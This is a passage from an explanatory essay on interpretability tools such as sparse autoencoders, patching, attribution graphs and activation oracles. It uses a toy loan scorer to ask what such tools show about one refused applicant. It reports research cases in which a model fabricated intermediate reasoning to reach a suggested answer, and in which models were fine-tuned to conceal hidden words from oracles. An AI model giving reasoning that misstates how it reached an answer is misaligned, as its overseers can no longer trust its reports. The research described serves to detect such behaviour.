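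Absorption is harder to notice. Another dictionary had a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S" and was active on most such words, but on the word "short" it stayed at zero and a feature for "short" was active instead. The direction of the "short" feature contained a component of "starts with S" about a fifth as large as the main feature's, but the "short" feature was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. When the researchers deleted the "short" feature, the model's preference for the letter S fell sharply. Deleting the feature had no significant effect if they first removed its S component, so the model's first-letter information was in the "short" feature.

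The loss function encourages this. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are directions of length 1 at right angles, and the word "short" produces their sum. Representing the word with both features, each at strength 1, incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing along the sum needs a strength of only 1.41, the length of the sum, so its penalty is 1.41λ. Both options reconstruct the activation perfectly, so training favors the single feature. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data. The autoencoder recovered all four features when they were independent, but when one feature occurred only together with another, the autoencoder's version of the more general feature did not activate when the more specific one was present.

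They found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the size or sparsity didn't eliminate it. They tested only spelling, so how often absorption affects other concepts is less certain, but many concepts are nested in the same way. For example, a lender's encoder might have a feature for medical spending that doesn't activate for dialysis patients, who are among the sickest applicants, because a narrower feature for dialysis clinics also represents medical spending. An auditor who saw the inactive feature and concluded that the encoder didn't represent these patients' illness would be wrong.

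*HiPACE* (2026) uses the word absorption for a different failure, in which the dictionary keeps a general feature such as "fruit" and loses "apple", "banana" and "pear". Suppose k specific concepts are active, each adding a detail of size α, and every active feature adds a penalty of λ. Using a feature for each specific concept gives a loss of kλ. Using only the general feature gives a loss of λ plus an error of kα². The general feature alone therefore gives the lower loss once λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1), the threshold the paper derives. For three fruits and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.375. Depending on the penalty, a dictionary can fail to capture either the general concept's full range or the specific concepts.

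### Comparison with simpler tools

If features capture the concepts a model uses, they should help with practical tasks. The obvious alternative is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained with labels to find one concept in the raw activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared features with linear probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline appeared on a front page.

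The researchers imagined a practitioner who tries several ordinary methods on each task and keeps whichever does best on validation data. They then added feature-based probes to the options. With plenty of data, the practitioner chose a feature-based probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding these probes also brought no meaningful average gain when examples were few or unbalanced, where features should have had a better chance. Feature-based probes did no better when some labels were wrong, and they often did worse than an ordinary probe when the test data differed from the training data.

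The feature names helped explain one failure of a probe for the phrase "living room", which had drawn on a feature described as objects and materials related to scientific experiments. Restricting the probe to the most relevant feature improved its performance on altered text. The researchers also used features to find bad labels and misleading patterns in the data sets, but simple methods without features gave similar results.

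Other researchers have reported that classifiers built from features outperform ordinary ones. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that those studies used a simpler baseline that used only the last token, and that the advantage shrinks when the baseline uses the whole text. They don't think this explains the whole disagreement, because the studies also differed in other ways.

*CLaS-Bench* (2026) reports a larger gap. It tests whether editing a model's activations can make the model answer in a chosen language, using 70 questions in each of 32 languages. The score combines how often the answer is in the right language with how relevant it is. The plain method subtracts the average activations for the source language from the average for the target language and adds the resulting direction to the model's activations. On Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 84.5. The sparse-autoencoder version computes the same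 difference using feature activations and decodes the edited features. It scored 42.3, while asking the model in English to answer in the target language scored 67.7.

It is tempting to conclude that rewriting activations as features ruins them. The experiment can't establish that, because the two versions differed in several ways at once:

- The plain method could use any layer, and the researchers chose layer 20. Public dictionaries existed for only five layers, and they chose layer 25.
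- Both edits had a listed strength of 5, but that number measures a change to the activations in one case and a change to the features in the other. After decoding, the second can be larger or smaller.
- The text says that the feature version worked best at a strength of 15, which doesn't match the listed setting of 5.
- The dictionaries came from other researchers, and their training data may have covered some languages badly. The feature version scored 85.4 for Chinese and 10.0 for Japanese, while the plain method scored 97.6 and 84.6.

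*CLaS-Bench* also suggests reconstruction error as a cause, although its formula adds that error back. A fair test would use the same layer, match the size of the change that reaches the model, and train the dictionary on all 32 languages. For now, the result shows that the plain pipeline, as built, worked much better. It provides little evidence about individual named features, because the edit moved every feature whose average differed between languages.

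### Features in image encoders

The same method works on encoders trained without text. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) trained a dictionary of 32,000 features on DINOv2, an image encoder trained on unlabeled pictures. Systems for outlining objects used features that detect boundaries, and systems for estimating distance used features for three kinds of visual depth cue.

Classification relied partly on what the paper calls "Elsewhere" features, which are active everywhere in a picture except on the object being classified. Someone looking at the highlighted parts of a rabbit picture could easily mistake such a feature for a grass feature, when the classifier is using the rabbit-shaped gap. The paper also found that DINOv2's representations are partly dense, with many features active together, which conflicts with the method's underlying assumption of sparsity.

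*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests whether a feature has one meaning by measuring, with a separate image encoder, how similar the images that activate it are. On CLIP, larger and sparser dictionaries contained more features with a single meaning. Results were similar with either DINOv2 or a version of CLIP as the separate encoder. But neither encoder has named axes, so a person still has to say what the images have in common.

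*Sparse CLIP* (2026) cites earlier work in which most of CLIP's features responded only to images or only to text, even though CLIP's training pulls pictures and their captions together. For example, a feature might respond to photographs of dogs but not to the word "dog". A name taken from captions may therefore not fit a feature that responds to pictures. *Sparse CLIP* avoids this by requiring sparsity during CLIP's training, and reports features that respond to both images and text with little loss of performance. This method could suit a company building a new encoder, but it can't explain an encoder that has already been used to make decisions.

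### The case for features

Defenders of dictionaries rightly respond to the results on probes that a probe finds only what somebody thought to look for and had labels for. If a bank has no health records, it can't easily train a probe for illness, and nobody there may think to try. A dictionary lists candidate features without needing labels, and someone reading through it might notice one that follows payments to clinics. Lamsiyah and colleagues accept that a reusable vocabulary of features can support this kind of discovery, and Kantamneni and colleagues don't rule out that features help with tasks they didn't test. Once the dictionary has suggested a concept, the bank can collect labels for it and check with a probe. The absence of a feature is much weaker evidence than its presence, because the dictionary may have missed the concept, split it across several features or absorbed it into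 another.

Newer designs also reduce the faults. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, kept those that recurred most often, and used them as the starting point for a short training run. The resulting dictionaries were more stable and reconstructed activations almost as well as ordinary ones. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) ties the features of image models to typical examples in the data, and *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) regularizes the weights with the aim of making features more stable. *C²R* (2026) adds a rule that features should behave consistently across samples, which is meant to reduce splitting and absorption, and reports large improvements without worse reconstruction. *Tree SAE* (2026) builds the hierarchy of general and specific concepts into the dictionary.

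These are mostly the inventors' own results, and the standard measure of absorption still relies on first-letter tasks. A stable method can also be wrong, because it can make the same mistake every time. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activation space, not as a complete list of the features a model uses. That seems right. Features can still be widely used in an investigation, but a single feature is a poor basis for a legal explanation unless other evidence supports it.

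### What a named feature says about one refusal

The toy lender shows why even a perfect dictionary isn't enough. Its representation h = (x1 + x2, x1) is the sum of two features, overdrafts along (1, 1) and income along (1, 0). For the applicant, both have strength 1, so h = (2, 1) and the score is h1 − h2 = 1. Deleting the overdraft feature leaves (1, 0) and a score of 1, while deleting the income feature leaves (1, 1) and a score of 0. The overdraft feature is real, correctly named and active for this applicant, but it has no effect on her score.

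Correlation would not reveal this. If people with more overdrafts tend to have lower incomes, the overdraft feature will rise as scores fall, and a search for features related to low scores will find it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that this kind of evidence does not in general determine the effect of editing a feature. In an example they picked afterwards as an illustration, a model completes the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Deleting the feature their search ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while deleting the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

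The gradient, which measures how quickly the output changes as each activation changes, gives a better prediction. In the toy lender the gradient is (1, −1). Multiplying it by the edit that deletes overdrafts, (−1, −1), gives 0, and by the edit that deletes income, (−1, 0), gives −1. Both predictions are exact because the scorer is linear. Guo and colleagues tested four pairs of models and dictionaries. In cases where a deletion had any effect, gradients correctly predicted whether it would raise or lower the output 91 to 97 per cent of the time. Probes were right in 17 to 35 per cent of those cases, perhaps partly because a probe that reads only the last token predicts no change for a feature that was active earlier in the text.

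So if an auditor finds that a feature named "illness" was active for a refused applicant, this suggests that the encoder registered something resembling illness, provided the name has passed tests on difficult cases. To find out whether it affected her score, the auditor has to edit the feature in her own record and run the scorer again. Lamsiyah and colleagues give the appropriate edit,

h′ = h + D·(z′ − z)

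where D is the dictionary, z her original features and z′ the altered ones. This leaves the dictionary's error as it was, so that the error doesn't get mixed up with the effect of the feature.

If editing this direction changes the customer's score, the auditor has evidence that the direction mattered to the result. But the direction might track the customer's spending rather than her health, and a large edit could create a representation that no real customer would have. If the score doesn't change, illness may still have counted against her through a narrower feature that represents it instead. In either case, the auditor still doesn't know how the encoder computed the feature from the customer's payments.

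## Experiments that trace the steps of a computation

To find out how an encoder turned a customer's payments into a feature and then a score, an auditor has to trace the calculation through the layers in between. One way is to copy internal states from one run of a network into another and see which copies change the output. More recently, researchers have replaced parts of a network with a substitute that is easier to interpret and mapped the links between the substitute's features.

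### Copying a state from one run into another

In activation patching, a researcher runs the network on two inputs that lead to different outputs, then repeats the second run with one internal state copied from the first. Lan and colleagues give the usual score for a component k, which is

Δ(k) = F(second run with k copied from the first) − F(second run)

where F is the chosen measure of the output. Dividing Δ(k) by the gap between the two original runs gives the share of the difference that the copy recovers.

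The toy applicant, x = (1, 1), has the representation h = (2, 1) and a score of 1. The earlier customer with the same overdrafts and an average income has h = (1, 1) and a score of 0. Copying the applicant's h1 into the customer's run changes the customer's representation to (2, 1) and the score to 1, so h1 recovers the whole difference in score. Copying h2 changes nothing, because it is 1 in both runs.

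The result depends on the comparison, though. Suppose the auditor instead uses the average applicant, who has h = (0, 0) and also scores 0. Copying h1 now gives (2, 0) and a score of 2, while copying h2 gives (0, 1) and a score of −1. So h1 recovers 200 per cent of the difference and h2 recovers −100 per cent. The overdrafts recorded in h2 don't affect the applicant's score, because h1 contains them too and the scorer cancels them out, but an auditor might conclude from the negative result that they count against her. The earlier customer is a better comparison because his record differs from hers only in income.

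Language models are mostly transformers, which contain two main types of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, using several attention heads in parallel. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process the information at each position. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) patched the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small on sentences of the form "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", and measured the model's raw score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. Copying the output of a single head in layer 9 recovered 1.02 times the difference in this measure between two sentences with different names. Copying the output of a head in layer 10 gave a strongly negative recovery. Both results match a circuit that other researchers had already published.

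Patching shows where an important step happens but not what that step does. The head in layer 9 might pass on the right name or the name's position in the sentence. For this reason, Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance from causal role. They recommend stating which operation a component supposedly performs, then predicting which later quantities an edit should change and which it should not.

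### Edits that mislead

Even a successful patch can support a false account. In the first section's three-coordinate example, adapted from Makelov, Lange and Nanda, an edit changed the output through a route the network doesn't normally use. The same could happen in a loan dispute. Suppose one unit of an encoder registers illness, which the scorer ignores, and another registers suspected fraud, which lowers the score. The fraud unit is zero for both a refused applicant, who is ill, and an accepted customer, who is not. If an auditor copied the value along a direction that mixes the two units from the applicant's run into the customer's, the edit could activate the fraud unit and lower the customer's score. The auditor might then wrongly conclude that the lender had marked the applicant down for being ill.

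A linear scorer is easy to check. It reads only the fraud unit, which was zero for both people before the edit, so neither of these units can explain why the two people's scores differed. When many nonlinear layers follow the edit, it is much harder to work out which part of a direction they read.

Deleting a component can also make it look unimportant when it isn't, because the network may have a backup. Suppose two units, u and v, both register illness, and the scorer subtracts the larger of the two from a customer's score. Both equal 1 for an ill customer and 0 for a healthy one, so illness lowers her score by one point. Deleting either unit leaves the other at 1 and the score unchanged, so an auditor who tested the units one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Copying u from her run into a healthy customer's run would lower his score by one point and reveal the effect.

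Lan and colleagues describe a common requirement that removing any part of a valid circuit should make the circuit perform worse. In this example, that requirement would exclude one of u and v from the circuit, even though both register illness and either can lower the score.

Real models also have backups. Hu and colleagues cite research in which later parts of a language model partly compensated for deleted attention heads, by an amount that varied with the input. Munigety found features in GPT-2 small that responded strongly to particular names. With fifteen of them deleted together, the model still answered 98 per cent of test prompts correctly. A backup could have compensated, or much of the relevant information may never have been in those features, which accounted for only 31 per cent of the variation in the activations.

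### Separating an edit from the damage it does

Editing a feature has a further complication, because a dictionary of features rebuilds activations imperfectly. Suppose a dictionary for the toy lender has the right features, overdrafts along (1, 1) and income along (1, 0), but gives them strengths of 0.8 and 0.9 for the applicant when both should be 1. It rebuilds her representation as

0.8·(1, 1) + 0.9·(1, 0) = (1.7, 0.8)

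The real representation is (2, 1), so the reconstruction error is (0.3, 0.2).

Overdrafts had no effect on her real score of 1, but deleting the overdraft feature can make it look as if they added 0.1. If the auditor deletes the feature and sends the scorer only what the dictionary rebuilds, the scorer receives (0.9, 0) and returns 0.9. The whole drop comes from discarding the error, because rebuilding her representation without deleting anything also gives 1.7 − 0.8 = 0.9. If the auditor adds the error back after the deletion, the scorer receives (1.2, 0.2) and returns 1.

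The formula in the previous section, h′ = h + D·(z′ − z), does this automatically, but the part of her income that the dictionary missed remains in the error. Deleting the income feature in the same way therefore gives (1.1, 1) and a score of 0.1, whereas removing her income completely would give 0. Lamsiyah and colleagues also suggest comparing the result with other edits of the same size and using replacement values that occur in real data.

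### From a list of features to a circuit

A circuit includes the dependencies between features as well as the features themselves. Suppose an auditor finds that features for pharmacy payments, illness and high spending were all active for a refused applicant. The payments feature might activate the illness feature, which lowers the score. Or it might activate the spending feature, which lowers the score while the illness feature has no effect. The same features are active in both cases, but her health counts against her only in the first. The auditor can tell the two circuits apart by suppressing the illness feature and leaving the spending feature alone, which would raise her score only if the scorer relies on illness.

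A sparse autoencoder describes activations at one point in a network but not the calculation that produced them. A transcoder imitates the calculation by predicting an MLP layer's output from its input, using a much wider layer in which few features are active at once. In 2024, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* reported training transcoders on language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and found them at least as sparse, faithful and readable as sparse autoencoders.

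In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic developed the cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer and can write to every later MLP layer. They substitute it for the MLP layers to produce a replacement model. Because this model makes errors, they build a corrected copy for each prompt by adding back whatever the transcoder got wrong and freezing the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others, at the original model's values. The copy then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models work the same way.

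An attribution graph is a map of the corrected copy. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features, the errors and the candidate outputs. The link from a source s to a target t has the strength

A = a_s · w

where a_s is how active the source is and w is how strongly it feeds the target on this prompt. The links into a feature add up to its total input, before the function that decides whether it becomes active.

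The imperfect dictionary above gives a small example. The weight from overdrafts to the score is (1, 1)·(1, −1) = 0, and the weight from income is (1, 0)·(1, −1) = 1. The applicant's graph therefore has links of 0.8 × 0 = 0 from overdrafts, 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 from income, and 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 from the error, which add up to her score of 1. The graph correctly shows that overdrafts contribute nothing to her score, and the error link measures how much of the score is left unexplained.

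### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from 2024. Haiku completed one prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised the whole answer.

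The researchers looked at texts that activated each feature, labelled the features and grouped similar ones by hand. In the resulting graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Together with features for naming a capital, the Texas features made the word "Austin" more likely. The graph also had direct links from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step calculation ran alongside a shortcut.

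The graph describes a substitute model, so they tested it on the real one. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on those for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model give answers that weren't capitals. They also ran the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas to find the features for California. When they replaced the Texas features with these on the original prompt, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

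The swap is strong evidence that the model used the middle step, because it produced the specific new answer the researchers predicted. The other tests are coarser. The researchers suppressed features by pushing them to a negative multiple of their normal value, well past zero. Their editing method also guarantees some of the predicted effects on features in earlier layers, so they treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

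### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that this share is hard to quantify, and that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate is based on their judgement about prompts they chose, so it can't be used as a success rate for anything else.

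Part of the loss comes from the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues report a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent for their largest transcoder on Haiku, with 30 million features, and 11.5 per cent for the largest on a smaller, 18-layer model. Without the corrections for each prompt, the smaller model's substitute picked the same next token as the original only half the time on a set of prompts that excluded the easiest predictions. In one graph, for a scrambled request to write malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace why Haiku had refused.

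Freezing the attention patterns also hides how the model computes where to attend. When Haiku correctly answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer to a feature for text that follows "(B)". It didn't show how the model identified option B as correct, because that calculation had helped determine the attention patterns. Graphs also omit inactive features by default. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and familiar names switch them off, so a made-up answer may depend on one of these features being inactive. A credit decision could similarly depend on the absence of something from the record, such as a regular salary.

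The corrected copy can also work differently from the original. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same edit in both, the effects were fairly similar one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. However, the graph's estimates of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of deleting the first feature in the original model. The graphs are therefore a good source of hypotheses, but researchers still have to test each important link.

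*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a more specific fault, in which a cross-layer transcoder leaves out an intermediate step. Suppose a network computes illness from pharmacy payments in one layer and a risk estimate from illness in the next. A faithful substitute needs a feature for each step, but a cross-layer transcoder can reproduce both layers' outputs with one payments feature that writes both results directly. Training penalises active features, so it can favour this shortcut, and the graph would then omit illness, the step the auditor was looking for. The paper demonstrates the fault in a toy model and gives only preliminary evidence from real language models, and its forum version describes the work as one week's research. However, Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the same risk. Because of this risk, a step's absence from such a graph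 is weak evidence that the network skipped it.

The work is also slow. Even after the researchers remove the less important parts, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links. Lindsey and colleagues say the overall picture usually becomes clear within one or two hours, and that validation takes more time. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) estimates a few hours for prompts of only tens of words. Grouping the features took human judgement because no automatic method the researchers tried was good enough. An expert may reasonably spend hours on one refusal disputed in court, but not on every rejected application.

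### Larger models and longer reasoning

After Anthropic (2025) released software for making these graphs on openly available models, the method spread. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to Gemma-3-4b-it, which handles both pictures and text, but still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends it to the image generator FLUX.1[schnell]. *ADAG* (2026) automates some of the interpretation by having a language model summarise what each group of nodes responds to and promotes. Most of its experiments use Llama 3.1 8B, and some are repeated on the larger Qwen3 32B. Anthropic also experimented with the graphs in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, a far more capable model than Haiku, according to the model's system card.

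Long reasoning is harder to trace because a modern model may write thousands of words of working, known as a chain of thought, before it answers. This working can also differ from the model's actual calculation. Lindsey and colleagues traced a case in which Haiku was given a suggested answer to a hard sum, worked backwards from it, and made up an intermediate result that would lead to it.

Two papers deal with long reasoning by tracing only part of the computation. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected tokens of the reasoning and combines the results into a compact graph for each sentence. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) investigates why a reasoning model writes "Wait" and reconsiders. Its graphs cover only what changed when further training turned an ordinary model into a reasoning model, with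 the rest of the computation left as background.

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) works on the text of the reasoning rather than the activations. It removes one step at a time and estimates how much each later step depended on it. On four reasoning models, its scores matched the models' behaviour better than those of alternative methods. The method can show that a conclusion depended on an earlier sentence, but not how the model got from that sentence to the conclusion. None of the three methods follows the full internal computation through a long chain of thought.

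### One graph is not a decision rule

Suppose a lender's system subtracts a point for gambling only if the customer's income is below average. Gambling is then linked to the score in a poorly paid gambler's graph but not in a well-paid gambler's. Both graphs are correct, but neither shows the rule that the effect of gambling depends on income. An applicant's right to an explanation concerns her own result, so a graph of her case could be useful evidence. But the Court of Justice also asked for the "procedure and principles actually applied", and a principle has to cover more than one applicant.

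Comparing many graphs would help, but different features can serve the same function in different cases. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completed with the word "during", looked for a feature active on all of them, and found none. Two applicants could likewise have graphs with no features in common even though the system refused them for the same reason.

A transcoder also has fixed weights between its features. These don't depend on the prompt, so they might reveal the general rule behind a computation, but most proved difficult to interpret. Because millions of features share the same space, two features can have a strong connection even if they are never active together. Weighting each connection by how often its features occur together removes many of these misleading connections, but it can also hide cases where one feature keeps another inactive.

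The researchers came close to a general account of how Haiku adds two numbers below 100. On 36 + 59, one path estimates the rough size of the answer while another works out that a 6 and a 9 give a last digit of 5. By looking only at features active on at least ten of the 10,000 possible sums, they found connections that followed this pattern across many problems. They also found mistakes in their labels by running every sum. From ordinary text, they had labeled one feature as representing any sum ending in 5, when it actually represented a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. A lender can't run every possible payment history, so a similar mistake in the label of an illness feature would be much harder to find.

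## Experiments that turn internal activity into sentences

An attribution graph takes an expert hours to read, and people or another model must name its features. Several research groups now train language models, called activation verbalizers, to take in activations and write sentences about them. Verbalizers come closer to direct interpretation than any other method, so they are the best test of the claim that no direct method exists.

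### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers questions about another model's activations, such as whether a conversation concerns medicine. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, describe the usual recipe, which Karvonen and colleagues published in 2025. The oracle is a copy of the target model with a small set of extra trained weights. Researchers run the target on a text and record its activation h at each of the last ten tokens. They then give the oracle a question with ten placeholder tokens in front of it. At each placeholder, they change the oracle's own activation r to

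r̃ = r + s·‖r‖·h/‖h‖

where ‖r‖ is the length of r and s is a strength, normally 1. The oracle then writes its answer.

The formula keeps the direction of h but discards its length. In the toy lender, an oracle would receive the same input for the applicant's representation (2, 1) as for (4, 2), although their scores are 1 and 2. Discarding the length probably loses less information in language models, because their layers mostly rescale their inputs anyway.

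Training an oracle requires questions with known answers. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples. In some, the target model was given an instruction, such as to talk about quantum mechanics, and the oracle learned to answer questions about the resulting activations. In others, the oracle learned to give a yes-or-no classification or the words surrounding the recorded activation. Researchers can write such examples only about things they already know, so an oracle has to generalise to answer questions about anything else.

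### Reading the state or guessing the text

An activation contains a lot of information about the text that produced it, so an oracle can roughly reconstruct the text and answer questions from the reconstruction, as any language model could if shown the text. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) call this text inversion in *Building Better Activation Oracles* and describe it as a major frustration in evaluating oracles.

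In a loan dispute, an oracle might work out from an activation that the applicant pays a dialysis clinic, and answer that she is ill. It would be a serious problem if the oracle had made that inference itself and the lender's encoder had registered only how much she spent.

Bauer and colleagues think the standard training questions make this worse. Many are about details of a prompt that the activations may not contain, which could teach the oracle to guess. To write better questions, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and ask about the later part. The answer had to be hard to work out from the text of the earlier part but plausibly present in the activations from that part. The new questions alone raised the chance-adjusted score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310. Using more layers, training on the target model's own writing and injecting the activations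 more strongly raised it to 0.435. They call the gain in capability marginal, but found that the new oracle was less vague and made things up less often.

A secret-word game more cleanly prevents an oracle from succeeding through text inversion. Researchers fine-tune a target model to give hints about a word without ever writing it, then ask the oracle for the word. Reconstructing the text can't help the oracle, because the word isn't in it. Torrielli and colleagues tested four oracles on twenty such words. When the oracles could answer freely, they named the right word in 22 to 43 per cent of cases, whereas guessing would succeed in at most 5 per cent. Oracles can therefore extract information that isn't in the text, although they were wrong in more than half of cases.

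### Whether an oracle's confidence means anything

An auditor could use an unreliable oracle if there were some sign of when its answers were wrong. Torrielli and colleagues compared five measures of confidence, using 6,000 samples for each measure and oracle. They checked how often a correct answer received higher confidence than an incorrect one, where a score of 0.5 is equivalent to chance.

Asking the oracle to rate its own confidence from 0 to 100 scored between 0.40 and 0.53, and one oracle wrote "100" almost every time. Asking the same question twenty times and counting how often the most common answer came up scored much better, at 0.72 to 0.89. For a model hiding the word "blue", an oracle gave 100 per cent confidence for both a right answer and a wrong one, but the agreement rate was 75 per cent for the right answer and 10 per cent for the wrong one.

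The oracle performed best when, instead of letting it write an answer, the researchers calculated the probability it assigned to each of the twenty candidate words and took the highest. Accuracy rose to between 53 and 65 per cent, and the confidence measure to between 0.92 and 0.96. Most of the wrong answers in free text had been generic words such as "secret" or "password", which took probability away from the correct word.

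An auditor looking for an unknown hidden goal has no list of candidates to score, but a court asking whether a lender relied on special categories of data does, because the GDPR names them. For the court, scoring each category would work better than asking the oracle an open-ended question. The list would need a "none of these" option, which the experiment never tested because every target model's hidden word was one of the twenty.

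In the same game, Bauer and colleagues kept an answer only if it appeared in at least eight of ten samples. This raised accuracy from 46.6 to 94.3 per cent but left only 19.4 per cent of the cases. The filter could be useful to a researcher looking for leads, but it is less useful to a lender that must explain its decision to every refused applicant.

### Oracles that stop reporting a concept

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on the particular model it will inspect can backfire. They fine-tuned copies of the language model Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and trained an oracle on each copy's activations.

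On models trained to give hints using only data from the game, an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the hidden word 94 per cent of the time. Oracles trained on a model hiding a different word named it 71 per cent of the time, and those trained on a model hiding the same word only 35 per cent. When one model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on a model hiding "leaf" gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the oracle trained on a model hiding "moon" did the reverse.

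The information had reached the oracle, because a linear probe could still identify the word from the oracle's own late activations far more often than chance. Removing the weights that fine-tuning had added to a group of middle layers restored much of the word's probability, so fine-tuning had probably changed how the oracle turned that information into an answer.

The study covers one model and five words, and the differences were smaller for models trained to refuse questions about the word. Still, an auditor can't assume that a specialised oracle is better. If illness never appears in the output of an oracle trained on a lender's model, the oracle may have learned to omit something that was present throughout its training.

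### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, dispensed with known answers. Their method, developed at Anthropic and published in May 2026, uses two models built from copies of the target. A verbalizer V receives an activation h and writes a description z. A reconstructor R receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training lowers the average of

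‖h − R(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the real activation as the target. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to smaller reconstruction errors.

The verbalizer writes nonsense at first because it has not been trained to take an activation in place of a word. In some early experiments, its text became garbled even though reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start, in which they cut off passages at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to summarize the features a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. Later training penalizes the verbalizer for drifting too far from the style of the summaries.

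Opus receives the text but not the activation, so the method starts from one model's guesses about what another is doing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases.

The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstruction error to the error from always guessing the average activation. Suppose the only activations are the toy applicant's (2, 1) and the earlier customer's (1, 1). Guessing their average, (1.5, 1), gives a squared error of 0.25 for each. If the reconstructions from the descriptions are (1.8, 1) and (1.2, 1), the squared error is 0.04 for each, and the fraction explained is 1 − 0.04/0.25 = 0.84. The real autoencoders reached 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 after full training.

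The descriptions also became more informative on three Claude models. Accuracy on one classification test with Opus 4.6 rose only from 83 to 86 per cent, but other gains were larger. These tests show that the training helps, but a language model given the original text would probably do well on all of them, so the results don't show that the answers required access to the activations.

The method requires a lot of computation. Applying it to the 27-billion-parameter model Gemma 3 took a day and a half of training on sixteen high-end processors. The verbalizer also writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a text longer than about ten thousand tokens is impractical.

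### Testing a description by editing it

The reconstructor makes it possible to test a description on the target model. Opus 4.6 was given a line of verse ending in "grab it", and its activation at the end of the line produced a description that mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and passed both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference, Δ, to the real activation:

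h′ = h + α·‖h‖·Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. At sufficient strength the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The edit succeeded about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were incoherent.

This is causal evidence, though adding a "mouse" direction might simply make the word "mouse" more likely anywhere. A second experiment avoids that objection. Opus 4.6 received a reward formula that favoured even numbers, then a request for a random odd number, and almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description of one activation. The resulting edit to the activation made odd answers more common than a random edit did, although the new wording contained no number. The setup was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public service.

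### Why good reconstruction does not make a description true

Suppose a verbalizer wrote "pays a dentist" for every applicant whose representation was (2, 1), and the reconstructor had learned to turn those words into (2, 1). Reconstruction would be perfect and the verbalizer would earn the full reward, even if none of those applicants had ever paid a dentist.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in the descriptions by paraphrasing them, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the reconstructor was mostly using the ordinary meaning of the text. But this check wouldn't catch the false claim about the dentist, because translation would preserve the claim's meaning.

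The errors the researchers found were usually less arbitrary. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. The wrong title still indicates that the subject is Korean history, which helps the reconstructor. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, reconstruction suffered more from losing true claims than false ones, and more from losing false but related claims than unrelated ones. These patterns were too noisy to verify any individual claim.

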